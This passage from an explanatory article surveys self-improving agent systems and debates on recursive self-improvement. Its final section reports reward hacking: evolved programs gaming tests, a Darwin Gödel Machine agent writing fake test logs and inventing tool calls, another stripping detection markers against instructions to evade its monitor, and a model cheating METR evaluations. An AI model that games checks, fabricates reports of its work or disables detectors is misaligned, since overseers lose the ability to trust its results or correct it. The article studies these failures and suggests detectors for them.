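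Suppose the archive has two agents, A with a score of 50% and B with 40%. The first factor is 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5 for A and 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.269 for B. If neither has any children, A's chance of being the next parent is 0.5/0.769, or 65%. Once A has one working child, its weight falls to 0.25 and B becomes slightly more likely to be chosen, at 52%. With four working children, A's weight is 0.1 and its chance is 27%. The original agent, which scored 20%, has a first factor of 0.047, but its chance never reaches zero.

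### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate of the gain. The SWE-bench scores come from the subset that guided the search, so they may also be too high. Zhang and colleagues report that the best SWE-bench agent performed about as well as the strongest open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had reproduced, but worse than the best commercial agents.

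A human programmer might also have made these changes. The agent's editing tool was extended to show selected lines and replace a specific passage, so the model no longer had to rewrite a whole file to change one line. Later versions made several attempts at a task, passed information about earlier attempts to later ones, and used a model to choose the best attempt. Requests for the same feature could lead to quite different code and scores, which is a reason to try more than one version.

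#### Removing self-modification or the archive

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39% when the original agent wrote every edit, as the fixed meta-agent does in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. So about 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain did not require agents to get better at modifying themselves. The other 11 points are a rough estimate of what self-modification added. Some of them may come from a larger budget, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with the original agent as editor cost about $10,000.

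The version without an archive did very badly, but it is a weak test of the archive's value. It continued from the latest working agent even when that agent's score had dropped, so it could not undo a bad edit. A version that always continued from the best agent is a more sensible alternative, and the full system beat it by 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. The history of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, and a search that always continued from the top scorer would probably have abandoned that lineage.

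The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance variation in its run alone is unlikely to explain an 8-point gap. Zhang and colleagues give no similar figure for SWE-bench, where each run is far more expensive.

#### Using the evolved agents with other models

If the search finds better tools and working methods, they should also help when a different model runs the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the model in the original and evolved agents:

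| Agent evolved on | Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

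The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, it scored three times as high as the original agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, but the Polyglot results hardly support this. Perhaps the Polyglot search mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't.

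Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the original agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, slightly more than the entire evolutionary run achieved. Evolution was still useful for someone who had to use o3-mini, but switching to a better model would have produced the same gain faster.

### A good coder may be a poor improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine treats a high score on coding tasks as a sign that an agent will be good at improving itself. This is plausible, because editing an agent's scaffold is a coding task. But an agent could raise its score by adding dozens of special rules that make its code harder to change. Its children would inherit the high score but be hard to improve.

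In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) looked for this mismatch in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. They measured how well the scores that guide each system's search correlate with an agent's long-term capacity for improvement. The correlations on the two benchmarks were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. Current performance therefore predicts an agent's potential only weakly.

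The objection is stronger outside coding. If the task is to write poems, an agent that gets better at it does not get better at editing Python, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would select for a skill that does not help agents rewrite their own code.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Schmidhuber co-developed, judges a possible parent by its whole *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all of its descendants. The estimate is simple:

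```
clade score = tests passed by the agent and its descendants
              / tests taken by the agent and its descendants
```

Suppose agent A passes 30 of 60 tests, and its two children pass 20 and 16. Agent B passes 24 of 60, and its two children pass 31 and 33. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule compares the agents' own scores, 50% and 40%. Since each has two children, it favours A by 65% to 35%. But A's clade, meaning A and its children, passed 66 of 180 tests (37%), while B's passed 88 (49%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore favours B, whose edits have led to better agents.

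Because a clade score from only a few tests is unreliable, the system uses *Thompson sampling* instead of always choosing the highest score. It draws a random plausible success rate for each agent and selects the agent with the highest draw. Draws vary widely for an agent with few tests, which gives it a reasonable chance of selection, but stay close to the observed rate after hundreds of tests. As the budget runs down, the system narrows all the draws, which shifts the search towards the strongest clades.

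The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new child on a batch of tasks straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead runs one task at a time and can choose any agent in the archive for each test, so it can stop testing a child that has failed nine tasks in a row. It creates a new agent only when the total number of tests, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. If the power were 0.5, 100 tests would allow about 10 agents, and 400 would allow about 20.

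At the end, the system picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate. For an agent that passed three tests out of three, there is still a 5% chance that its true rate is below about 47%. For one that passed 110 of 200, that figure is about 49%, so with a 5% threshold the system would choose the second agent.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with the true value of each clade could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof depends on the simplifying assumptions that only the final agent matters, tests are repeatable, proofs use no resources, and every self-modification uses the same amount. The true value is the expected score of the best descendant the agent will have by the end of the search, while the estimate in the formula averages the results of descendants that already exist. The system partly corrects for this difference by testing stronger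 agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The theorem gives a reason to measure descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that the practical system makes optimal choices.

In the experiments, the clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with long-term improvement on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. The best SWE-bench agent scored 56.7%, compared with 53.3% and 50.0% for the two older methods, and the search used 2.38 times less processor time. These percentages match 34, 32 and 30 tasks solved out of 60. If the test was that small, the best agent solved only two more tasks than the second best, so the reduction in processor time is probably the more important result. The comparison with the Self-Improving Coding Agent is incomplete because that system ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

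*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* uses a judge to compare agents in pairs and converts the wins and losses into a ranking, which determines how often each agent becomes a parent. The same paper describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent gives feedback on each coding task before the full test and evolves along with the coding agent.

### Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

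Better parent selection doesn't change how an agent produces its next version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the instructions for diagnosing failures, and agents couldn't edit them. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts that procedure inside the program that evolves. Jenny Zhang led the work on both systems.

A *hyperagent* contains a task agent, which solves the problem, and a meta-agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta-agent received only an instruction to modify any part of the code, the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds left. The program could then change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of times it called the model. The archive and selection rule were similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the midpoint in the selection formula was the average score of the three best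 agents instead of a fixed 50%.

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the median score for Hyperagents across five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267. This gain of about 18 percentage points compares with 16.5 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, although Hyperagents' final score was lower. Hyperagents therefore improved about as much at coding without instructions designed for it.

The more important tests were outside coding. In one, agents read machine-learning papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, they wrote reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements during training so that it learns which ones to repeat. During the search, agents wrote rewards for walking forward. In the held-out test, they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible.

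| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with instructions rewritten for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The figures for the evolved systems are medians of five runs on held-out tests. The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 on paper review greatly overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, and random guessing would get about half of them right. A human-designed reviewer agent scored 0.630, which is within the 95% interval for hyperagents (0.590 to 0.750), so the advantage over human design is uncertain.

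The zeros for the reduced versions also need careful reading, because they suggest that in most runs those versions never produced usable answers. An agent also had to pass short tests in both subjects before it could take the longer ones, so failure in one subject could lower its score in the other. The robot results are a clearer comparison, because even the version with a fixed meta-agent made progress there. Making the meta-agent editable raised the score from 0.213 to 0.372, a difference Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant.

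Hyperagents were not significantly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine with rewritten instructions on either task, but they found a better kind of solution to the robot problem. Their rewards almost always made the robot jump, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's often only made it stand tall. The main practical benefit of hyperagents is that nobody had to write new instructions for each subject.

#### What the meta-agents added

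Some hyperagents wrote code to record scores from every round and check whether they were improving. Others stored written notes for later versions. In one set of notes, a hyperagent compared a paper reviewer that was 63% accurate but accepted only 25% of papers with another that was 61% accurate and accepted 53%. A later version of the reviewer accepted 94%, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The hyperagent recorded this as an overcorrection, and its next edit added explicit reasons for rejecting a paper.

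To test whether these changes made the meta-agents better improvers in general, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept each meta-agent fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The best graders from the evolved hyperagents had a median score of 0.630, while those from the original hyperagent scored 0.0. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta-agent, the part that writes improvements. Moving only the evolved meta-agent gave 0.620, while moving only the evolved task agent gave 0.100.

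This is the best direct evidence here that a system has become better at improving agents as well as at its original tasks. The size of the effect is less clear, because the starting grader also failed to use the required format. Random choices among the four possible grades would score about 0.25. The evolved meta-agents may have added little more than good general practices, such as keeping records and checking outputs, but those are useful on almost any task. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the gains accelerate.

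### Sharing experience between lineages

In the systems above, each agent has a single parent. Suppose one lineage develops a better editing tool and another learns to check its solutions before submitting them. No agent will have both improvements unless one lineage develops the other's independently or, in systems that let agents read the whole archive, copies it. Crossover solves a similar problem in ordinary genetic programming.

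*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats a group of agents as the unit that evolves. Members share records of what they have tried, and new agents can combine improvements from several lineages. The paper reports that this performed much better than evolving the same number of agents individually. Most of the gain came from better tools and working methods, and it carried over to both GPT and Claude models. Groups also needed fewer rounds to repair faults in the scaffold, because working agents could guide the repair of broken ones.

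Reading other agents' records takes extra tokens, so equal numbers of agents don't mean equal token use. Sharing could also make the lineages more alike, as frequent migration between islands does to their populations.

### What people still decide

None of these systems can change everything about itself:

| System | What it can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The model, the meta-utility and the tasks behind it |
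| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | The agents it designs | The meta-agent, the model and the validation data |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the benchmarks, the diagnosis instructions, the archive rules and parent selection |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The model, the benchmarks, and the rules for selection and testing |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta-agent | The model, the evaluator, the task data, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, parent selection |
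| Group-Evolving Agents | The agents' tools and workflow | The model and the benchmarks |

In the hyperagents experiments, agents could not edit their evaluator, a restriction meant to stop them from gaming it and to make runs comparable. The hyperagents paper also reports preliminary results from letting agents edit the rule for selecting parents. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that an agent could eventually rewrite the code that trains its model, but its experiments left this out because training a large model requires so much computing.

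The benchmark also determines what counts as an improvement. Schmidhuber's utility function includes computation time, so a slower program must produce enough extra reward to make up for the delay. SWE-bench and Polyglot count only solved tasks. The best agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine cost more to run than the original, partly because they make several attempts at each task. The selection rule ignores this cost, so an agent that solved one more task at ten times the cost would still rank higher.

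## Measuring whether self-improvement compounds

A self-improving system compounds if each improvement makes the next one larger. A rising benchmark score can't establish this, because there are three claims to separate:

1. *The system got better at its task.* The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench supports a claim of this kind.
2. *The system got better at improving.* With the same starting program and the same budget, the new version finds a larger improvement than the old version would. The hyperagents that made better graders on an unfamiliar task are evidence for this.
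3. *Each gain makes the next one larger.* Evidence for this has to come from a series of versions, each of which helps to produce its successor.

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue, meaning how much extra intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a more practical test. A system shows *recursive gain* if it helps to build a successor that can achieve a further improvement of similar size with less work, or a bigger one with the same resources. The paper counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a sequence of systems.

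### A simple model

Suppose each round's gain is r times the gain in the round before:

```
gain in round n       = g × r^(n-1)
total after n rounds  = g × (1 - r^n) / (1 - r)     (or g × n, if r = 1)
```

With a first gain g of 10 points, small differences in r soon matter a lot:

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in round 2 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| Gain in round 5 | 0.6 | 10 | 20.7 |
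| Total after 5 rounds | 19.4 | 50 | 74.4 |
| Total after 10 rounds | 20.0 | 100 | 260 |

At r = 0.5 there is a feedback loop, since every gain produces another, but the total never passes 20 points. At r = 1 growth is steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Weak feedback is common. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of chip design, which relies on demanding software. Better chips run that software faster, but chips haven't improved at a runaway rate.

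An agent can become a better improver while r stays below 1, because the easy improvements tend to be found first. If each version is 20% better at finding improvements, but the same effort yields only 60% as much on the remaining problems, r is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the total levels off at about 36 points.

The model leaves out how long each round takes. Suppose the first round takes a month and gains 10 points, while the second gains only 9 but takes 0.8 months. Progress has risen from 10 points a month to about 11, although r is 0.9. Extra computers or staff can have the same effect by running more experiments in parallel. A graph of capability over time can therefore curve upwards even when each step takes more work than the last. But if every round includes an experiment that takes a fixed time, rounds can't get shorter than that.

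A test's maximum score can also distort r. An agent that already solves 95% of a test can gain at most five more percentage points, so r will appear to fall even if the agent is still getting better on harder tasks.

Estimating r takes much more data than detecting one improvement. After a gain of 10 points, the second gain would be 8 points if r = 0.8 and 12 points if r = 1.2. Measuring that second gain with a standard error of about one point takes roughly 5,000 tasks per version, assuming scores near 50% and a separate random sample of tasks for each version. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing one version would cost about $29,000, more than the entire original run. Testing both versions on the same tasks would reduce the number needed, but 60 would still be far too few.

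### A faster kernel for Gemini

AlphaEvolve has already helped to train Gemini, the family of models that writes its edits. Google DeepMind reports that the system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications, which made one *kernel* (a small routine that runs on the chip) 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The difference between 23% and 1% follows from Amdahl's law. If a component takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

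```
new time / old time = (1 - f) + f / s
```

A kernel that is 1.23 times as fast saves 18.7% of its own running time. If that saving cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3% of the total. Even a kernel that took no time would cut training time by only about 5%. A second speed-up of 23% would save 0.8% instead of 1%, because the kernel now takes up a smaller share of training time.

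Cutting Gemini's training time by 1% saves a lot of money when a run uses thousands of chips, but the resulting model is the same. The effect on engineers' time may matter more for compounding. Google DeepMind says this kind of kernel work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort, which frees the experts for other work. Google Cloud says a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. These are all Google's own figures.

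### ASI-Evolve

In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) applied one evolutionary system to three parts of AI development: model architecture, training data and learning algorithms. The system extends the usual evolutionary loop with a library of notes from research papers, which supplies ideas for the prompts, and a language model that condenses the long logs of each experiment into lessons for later rounds.

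**Architecture.** The system looked for better forms of linear attention, which processes long texts with less computation than standard language models need. It started from DeltaNet, a human design. Over 1,773 rounds, it trained small models of about 20 million parameters (weights), then retested the promising designs at 340 million, where 105 beat DeltaNet. The researchers trained five of these at 1.3 billion parameters. The best one beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, while Mamba2, another human design, beat it by 0.34.

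The published scores also allow a breakdown by type of benchmark:

| Design | Gain on benchmarks used in the search | Gain on six other benchmarks | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| Best evolved design | 1.52 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Average of the five evolved designs | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

Most of the best design's advantage came from the benchmarks that had guided the search. Its score was also the highest of five results, while Mamba2 had only one entry. The average of the five is a fairer comparison, and it beats Mamba2 by 0.22 points instead of 0.63. Xu and colleagues also warn that their system doesn't write low-level chip code, so the new designs might not run as fast as the best human ones.

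New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* concluded from the figures 0.97 and 0.34 that the system was nearly three times faster at improving itself, but these figures are differences in benchmark scores and don't measure speed.

**Training data.** The system wrote rules for cleaning a web text dataset that cut it from 672 billion tokens to 504 billion. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned text averaged 44.13 on 18 benchmarks, compared with 40.17 for the original text and 42.42 for DCLM, the best human-curated alternative. Four multiple-choice tests account for 88% of the 3.96-point gain over the original text. The model trained on the original text scored near chance on all four, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer questions in that format. The average gain on the other 14 tests was about 0.6 points.

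The search for new learning algorithms started from GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method. After 300 rounds, ten new algorithms beat GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model, and three of them held up across all the subjects tested on a 14-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was from 67.5% to 80.0% on a mathematics contest. All the reported scores on that contest are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the test had 40 questions and the gain was five more correct answers.

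These results are good evidence that program search can improve AI architectures, data and algorithms. They don't test compounding, because the improvements went into separate models, and none of those models was used to propose the next change. Lessons did accumulate within the search, since 78% of the strong architectures from its second half built on designs found before round 900. People also set the direction. Lead author Weixian Xu told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that humans always propose the purpose and core ideas of an experiment.

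doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to a closed loop. The company had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash examine its own network and add a small program that reads the network's internal state. Its accuracy on two mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%. This is the company's own result, and it describes one improvement. To test for compounding, the 71% version would have to look for the next change, with the same budget, and do better than the 64% version.

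### Measurements of whole companies

Company-wide measurements avoid the problem of measuring single components, but they mostly cover ordinary coding agents, which write, run and correct code for employees. Evolutionary search is at most a small part of that work.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint, "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a systematic error in their judgement would affect the result. A change in the kinds of task people delegate could also raise the share without making research faster.

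If the 26% were a share of staff time, and Claude's part of the work took people no time, staff could do about 1.35 times as much as before (1/0.74). Claude would have to lead half the work to double their output. The real effect could be smaller, since people still check the results, or larger, since Claude may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

This fits with the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on a model it released the same month. The report found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI, but that does not rule out a 50% increase or a doubling that began a few weeks earlier.

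Measures of output have grown much faster. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but by then people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law. If writing code took 40% of a project's time and became eight times as fast, the whole project would move only about 1.5 times as fast.

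### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the strength of the whole loop. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. Algorithmic efficiency, in their model, is the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of its three links:

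```
(% more efficiency per 1% more research effort)          1
× (research effort added per capability point)           0.09
× (capability points per unit of log efficiency)         6.5

= 0.585
```

Progress accelerates only if the product of the links is above 1, so the product has the same role as r in the simple model. The first link is 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is a rough estimate that each point of capability has added about 9% to research productivity since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. The third comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

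If algorithmic efficiency doubles, the index rises by about 4.5 points. If each point increases research effort by 9%, effort becomes about 1.5 times as large, and efficiency then rises by the same factor. For each trip around the loop to produce as large a gain as the last, efficiency would have to double again, which requires an increase in research effort of about 15% a point.

By the same arithmetic, AlphaEvolve's kernel adds about 0.065 index points and raises research productivity by about 0.6%, if its 1% saving in training time is counted as a 1% gain in efficiency.

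With a product of 0.585, AI progress need not slow down soon, because companies are still adding staff and computers. Feedback amplifies those additions. If the three links stayed constant, an outside push worth 10 points on its own would eventually be worth 10/(1 − 0.585), or about 24.

The estimate is fragile, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise the first link to about 2.1 and lower the break-even point to about 7%, below the 9% they estimate. An error in the other direction is just as possible. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return on it is lower and the break-even point is higher.

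The links can also weaken as AI improves. AI might speed up coding but not the choice of what to study, or generate ideas faster than the available chips can test them. Cunningham and colleagues show that when AI improves only one of two necessary algorithms, progress spurts, then stalls once the other algorithm uses most of the compute. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. For example, a kernel that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, which is also where evolutionary search works best. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly notes that a change to one component may not improve a system's general research ability.

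### The dispute over acceleration

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build its successors. He has access to unreleased models and internal research that outsiders can't see. But a faster pace would not by itself show that AI caused it, since companies were also buying more chips. Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling is compatible with his view if the increase was smaller or very recent.

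Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Mint that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. This is a reason to expect the loop to strengthen, and a strong one if human labour is the main constraint. Amdahl's law also supports the argument, because removing the last human steps increases speed the most. If people do 10% of the work and the rest takes no time, research runs ten times as fast than if people did all of it, and cutting the human share to 5% makes it 20 times as fast. A low estimate of r today could therefore be a poor guide to a laboratory with almost no human steps. The argument is weaker if the constraint is a training run that takes weeks on every available chip.

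Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on its own but appears to be growing. In a 2026 research note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, add that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they consider the effect of better AI on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link.

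In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam raised a different objection, that AI capability was rising no faster than before. If AI were already adding a lot to research, the rate should have gone up, especially since staff and chips had also increased. This is a good argument against a large effect that has already happened, but a weaker one against a recent effect, because months can pass between an improvement in research methods and the release of a model that benefits from it.

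John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that for years people have used each generation of models to write code for the next. He said experiments in having AI models train and improve new AI systems had brought only minor improvements, without big creative leaps. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu and colleagues (2026) that has not been peer-reviewed, similarly concludes that the published experiments don't establish that improvement reliably accelerates. It finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones.

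People disagree partly because they define recursive self-improvement differently. Some use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, which has been true for years, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter meaning and says the company is "not there yet", which is consistent with Amodei's statement that the process is starting. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) was proposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

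### A measurement that would divide the two sides

The most useful measurement would be how much each extra point of AI capability adds to research productivity when staff, computing and time are held constant. A company could randomly assign an older or a newer model to comparable research teams with the same budget. Each team would try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level, and the company would check the results on held-out tests. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that, to sustain acceleration, a model five points stronger on the index would have to be worth a little over twice as much research effort as the weaker one. Their current estimate implies about 1.6 times as much. Amodei and Aguirre's case would be much stronger if the measured gain exceeded the threshold, or rose towards it with each new model.

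Such a trial would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper ways to measure how much computing power limits research, which also affects the result. One is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. They also want companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced.

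Researchers could run a smaller version now for self-rewriting agents. They could take agents from the start, middle and end of a run and give each the same original program to improve and the same number of rounds. The hyperagents study compared meta-agents from the start and end of a run in much the same way. Adding agents from the middle would show whether the ability to improve agents was still growing late in the run or had levelled off. To estimate r, researchers could run a separate series in which each agent starts from its predecessor's best program, so that the results also reflect the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

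## Detecting programs that cheat the evaluator or lose safeguards

A score is useful only if the program got it by doing the task. *Evaluator exploitation*, or reward hacking, means raising the score some other way. It doesn't require intent to deceive. If an evaluator doesn't check for empty answers, a program that stops early and returns nothing may get full marks. A self-rewriting agent can do its tasks as intended and still become less safe, because an edit may remove a safeguard that the evaluator never tests.

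### Why selection makes exploits more likely

Suppose 1 variant in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator and outscores every honest program. Someone who asks a model for a single program has a 0.1% chance of getting the exploit. For a search that produces 3,000 variants and returns the best one, the chance is

```
1 - 0.999^3000 = 1 - 0.050 = 95%
```

According to Bäuerle and colleagues, an AlphaEvolve run can generate tens of thousands of programs. At a hypothetical rate of 1 program in 10,000 exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance of producing at least one that does. Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but don't say how often it occurred.

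The exploit also spreads once it is in the archive. Suppose 99 legitimate circle-packing programs each score 2.60 and one exploit scores 3.00. Under the exponential selection rule described earlier, with a temperature of 0.05, the exploit has about 2,980 times the weight of each other program, so it has a 97% chance of being the next parent. Its children inherit the exploit and can refine it. Islands slow this spread, but the search will still return the exploit at the end.

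### Cases from digital evolution

The problem is older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolved programs, simulated creatures and robots. Several involve GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by genetic programming and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

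In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files when it ran, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that variant and all its peers, so the scores alone did not show which program was responsible. In a similar case, GenProg produced programs that evaded a limit on processor time by sleeping forever, which uses no processor time.

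Evolved programs can exploit flaws in a simulation just as they exploit flaws in a test. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the simulator to store as a number, so the value overflowed and sometimes came out as zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

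A program can cheat the evaluator by exploiting a pattern in the test data. One group evolved small neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks ignored the objects almost entirely. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by doing the opposite of whatever had worked last time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

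Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, so their collection shows how varied exploits are but can't be used to estimate how often they occur. In the GenProg cases, the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the score or banning certain behaviour.

### Exploits in AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but its users still encountered exploits, such as the redefined list described earlier. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The exploits the critique agent missed tended to be ones nobody had thought to list.

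Georgiev and colleagues trace some exploits in their experiments to conditions that the evaluator checked only at sample points, and others to unreliable answers from cheap language models. The second source of error is hard to remove. If a model used as a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, a search that submits 300 bad answers has a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted.

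An exploit may not do the intended task at all. This differs from the overfitting that Pelleriti and colleagues found, in which a program does the task but performs worse on new cases.

### The agent that disabled its detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents sometimes reported using tools they had not used. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log of its code passing a set of tests. The log became part of the model's input, and the agent later treated its changes as tested. This tended to happen when the record of earlier tool calls was very long.

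The researchers then used the same evolutionary method to look for agents without this fault. They gave each agent three tasks. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding invented tool calls, and up to two if it also used tools every time it called the model.

To detect invented calls, the researchers had the scaffold put special markers in its record of each real call. A model that invented a call would imitate the earlier records, including their markers, so a marker in the model's own text meant the call was fake. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. Its last edit removed the markers from the records, although the instructions said not to change them, so the model could still invent calls without being detected.

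The researchers had hidden the detection code from the agents because exploits were more common when agents could read it. Hiding it wasn't enough, because the agent still controlled the records that the detector read. The agent with the second-highest score, 1.67, had made real progress on the fault, so choosing by score alone would have picked the wrong agent.

The model may have removed the markers to raise the score or just to tidy the format of the records. Selection would have favoured the edit in either case. Sakana AI says the researchers caught it quickly because the archive records every change in a lineage. A more reliable detector would use software outside the agent to record which tools ran, then compare that record with the agent's claims.

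### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of counting exploits

After detecting an exploit, evaluators still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than an evolutionary search. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR then estimated the model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it could complete in half of its attempts.

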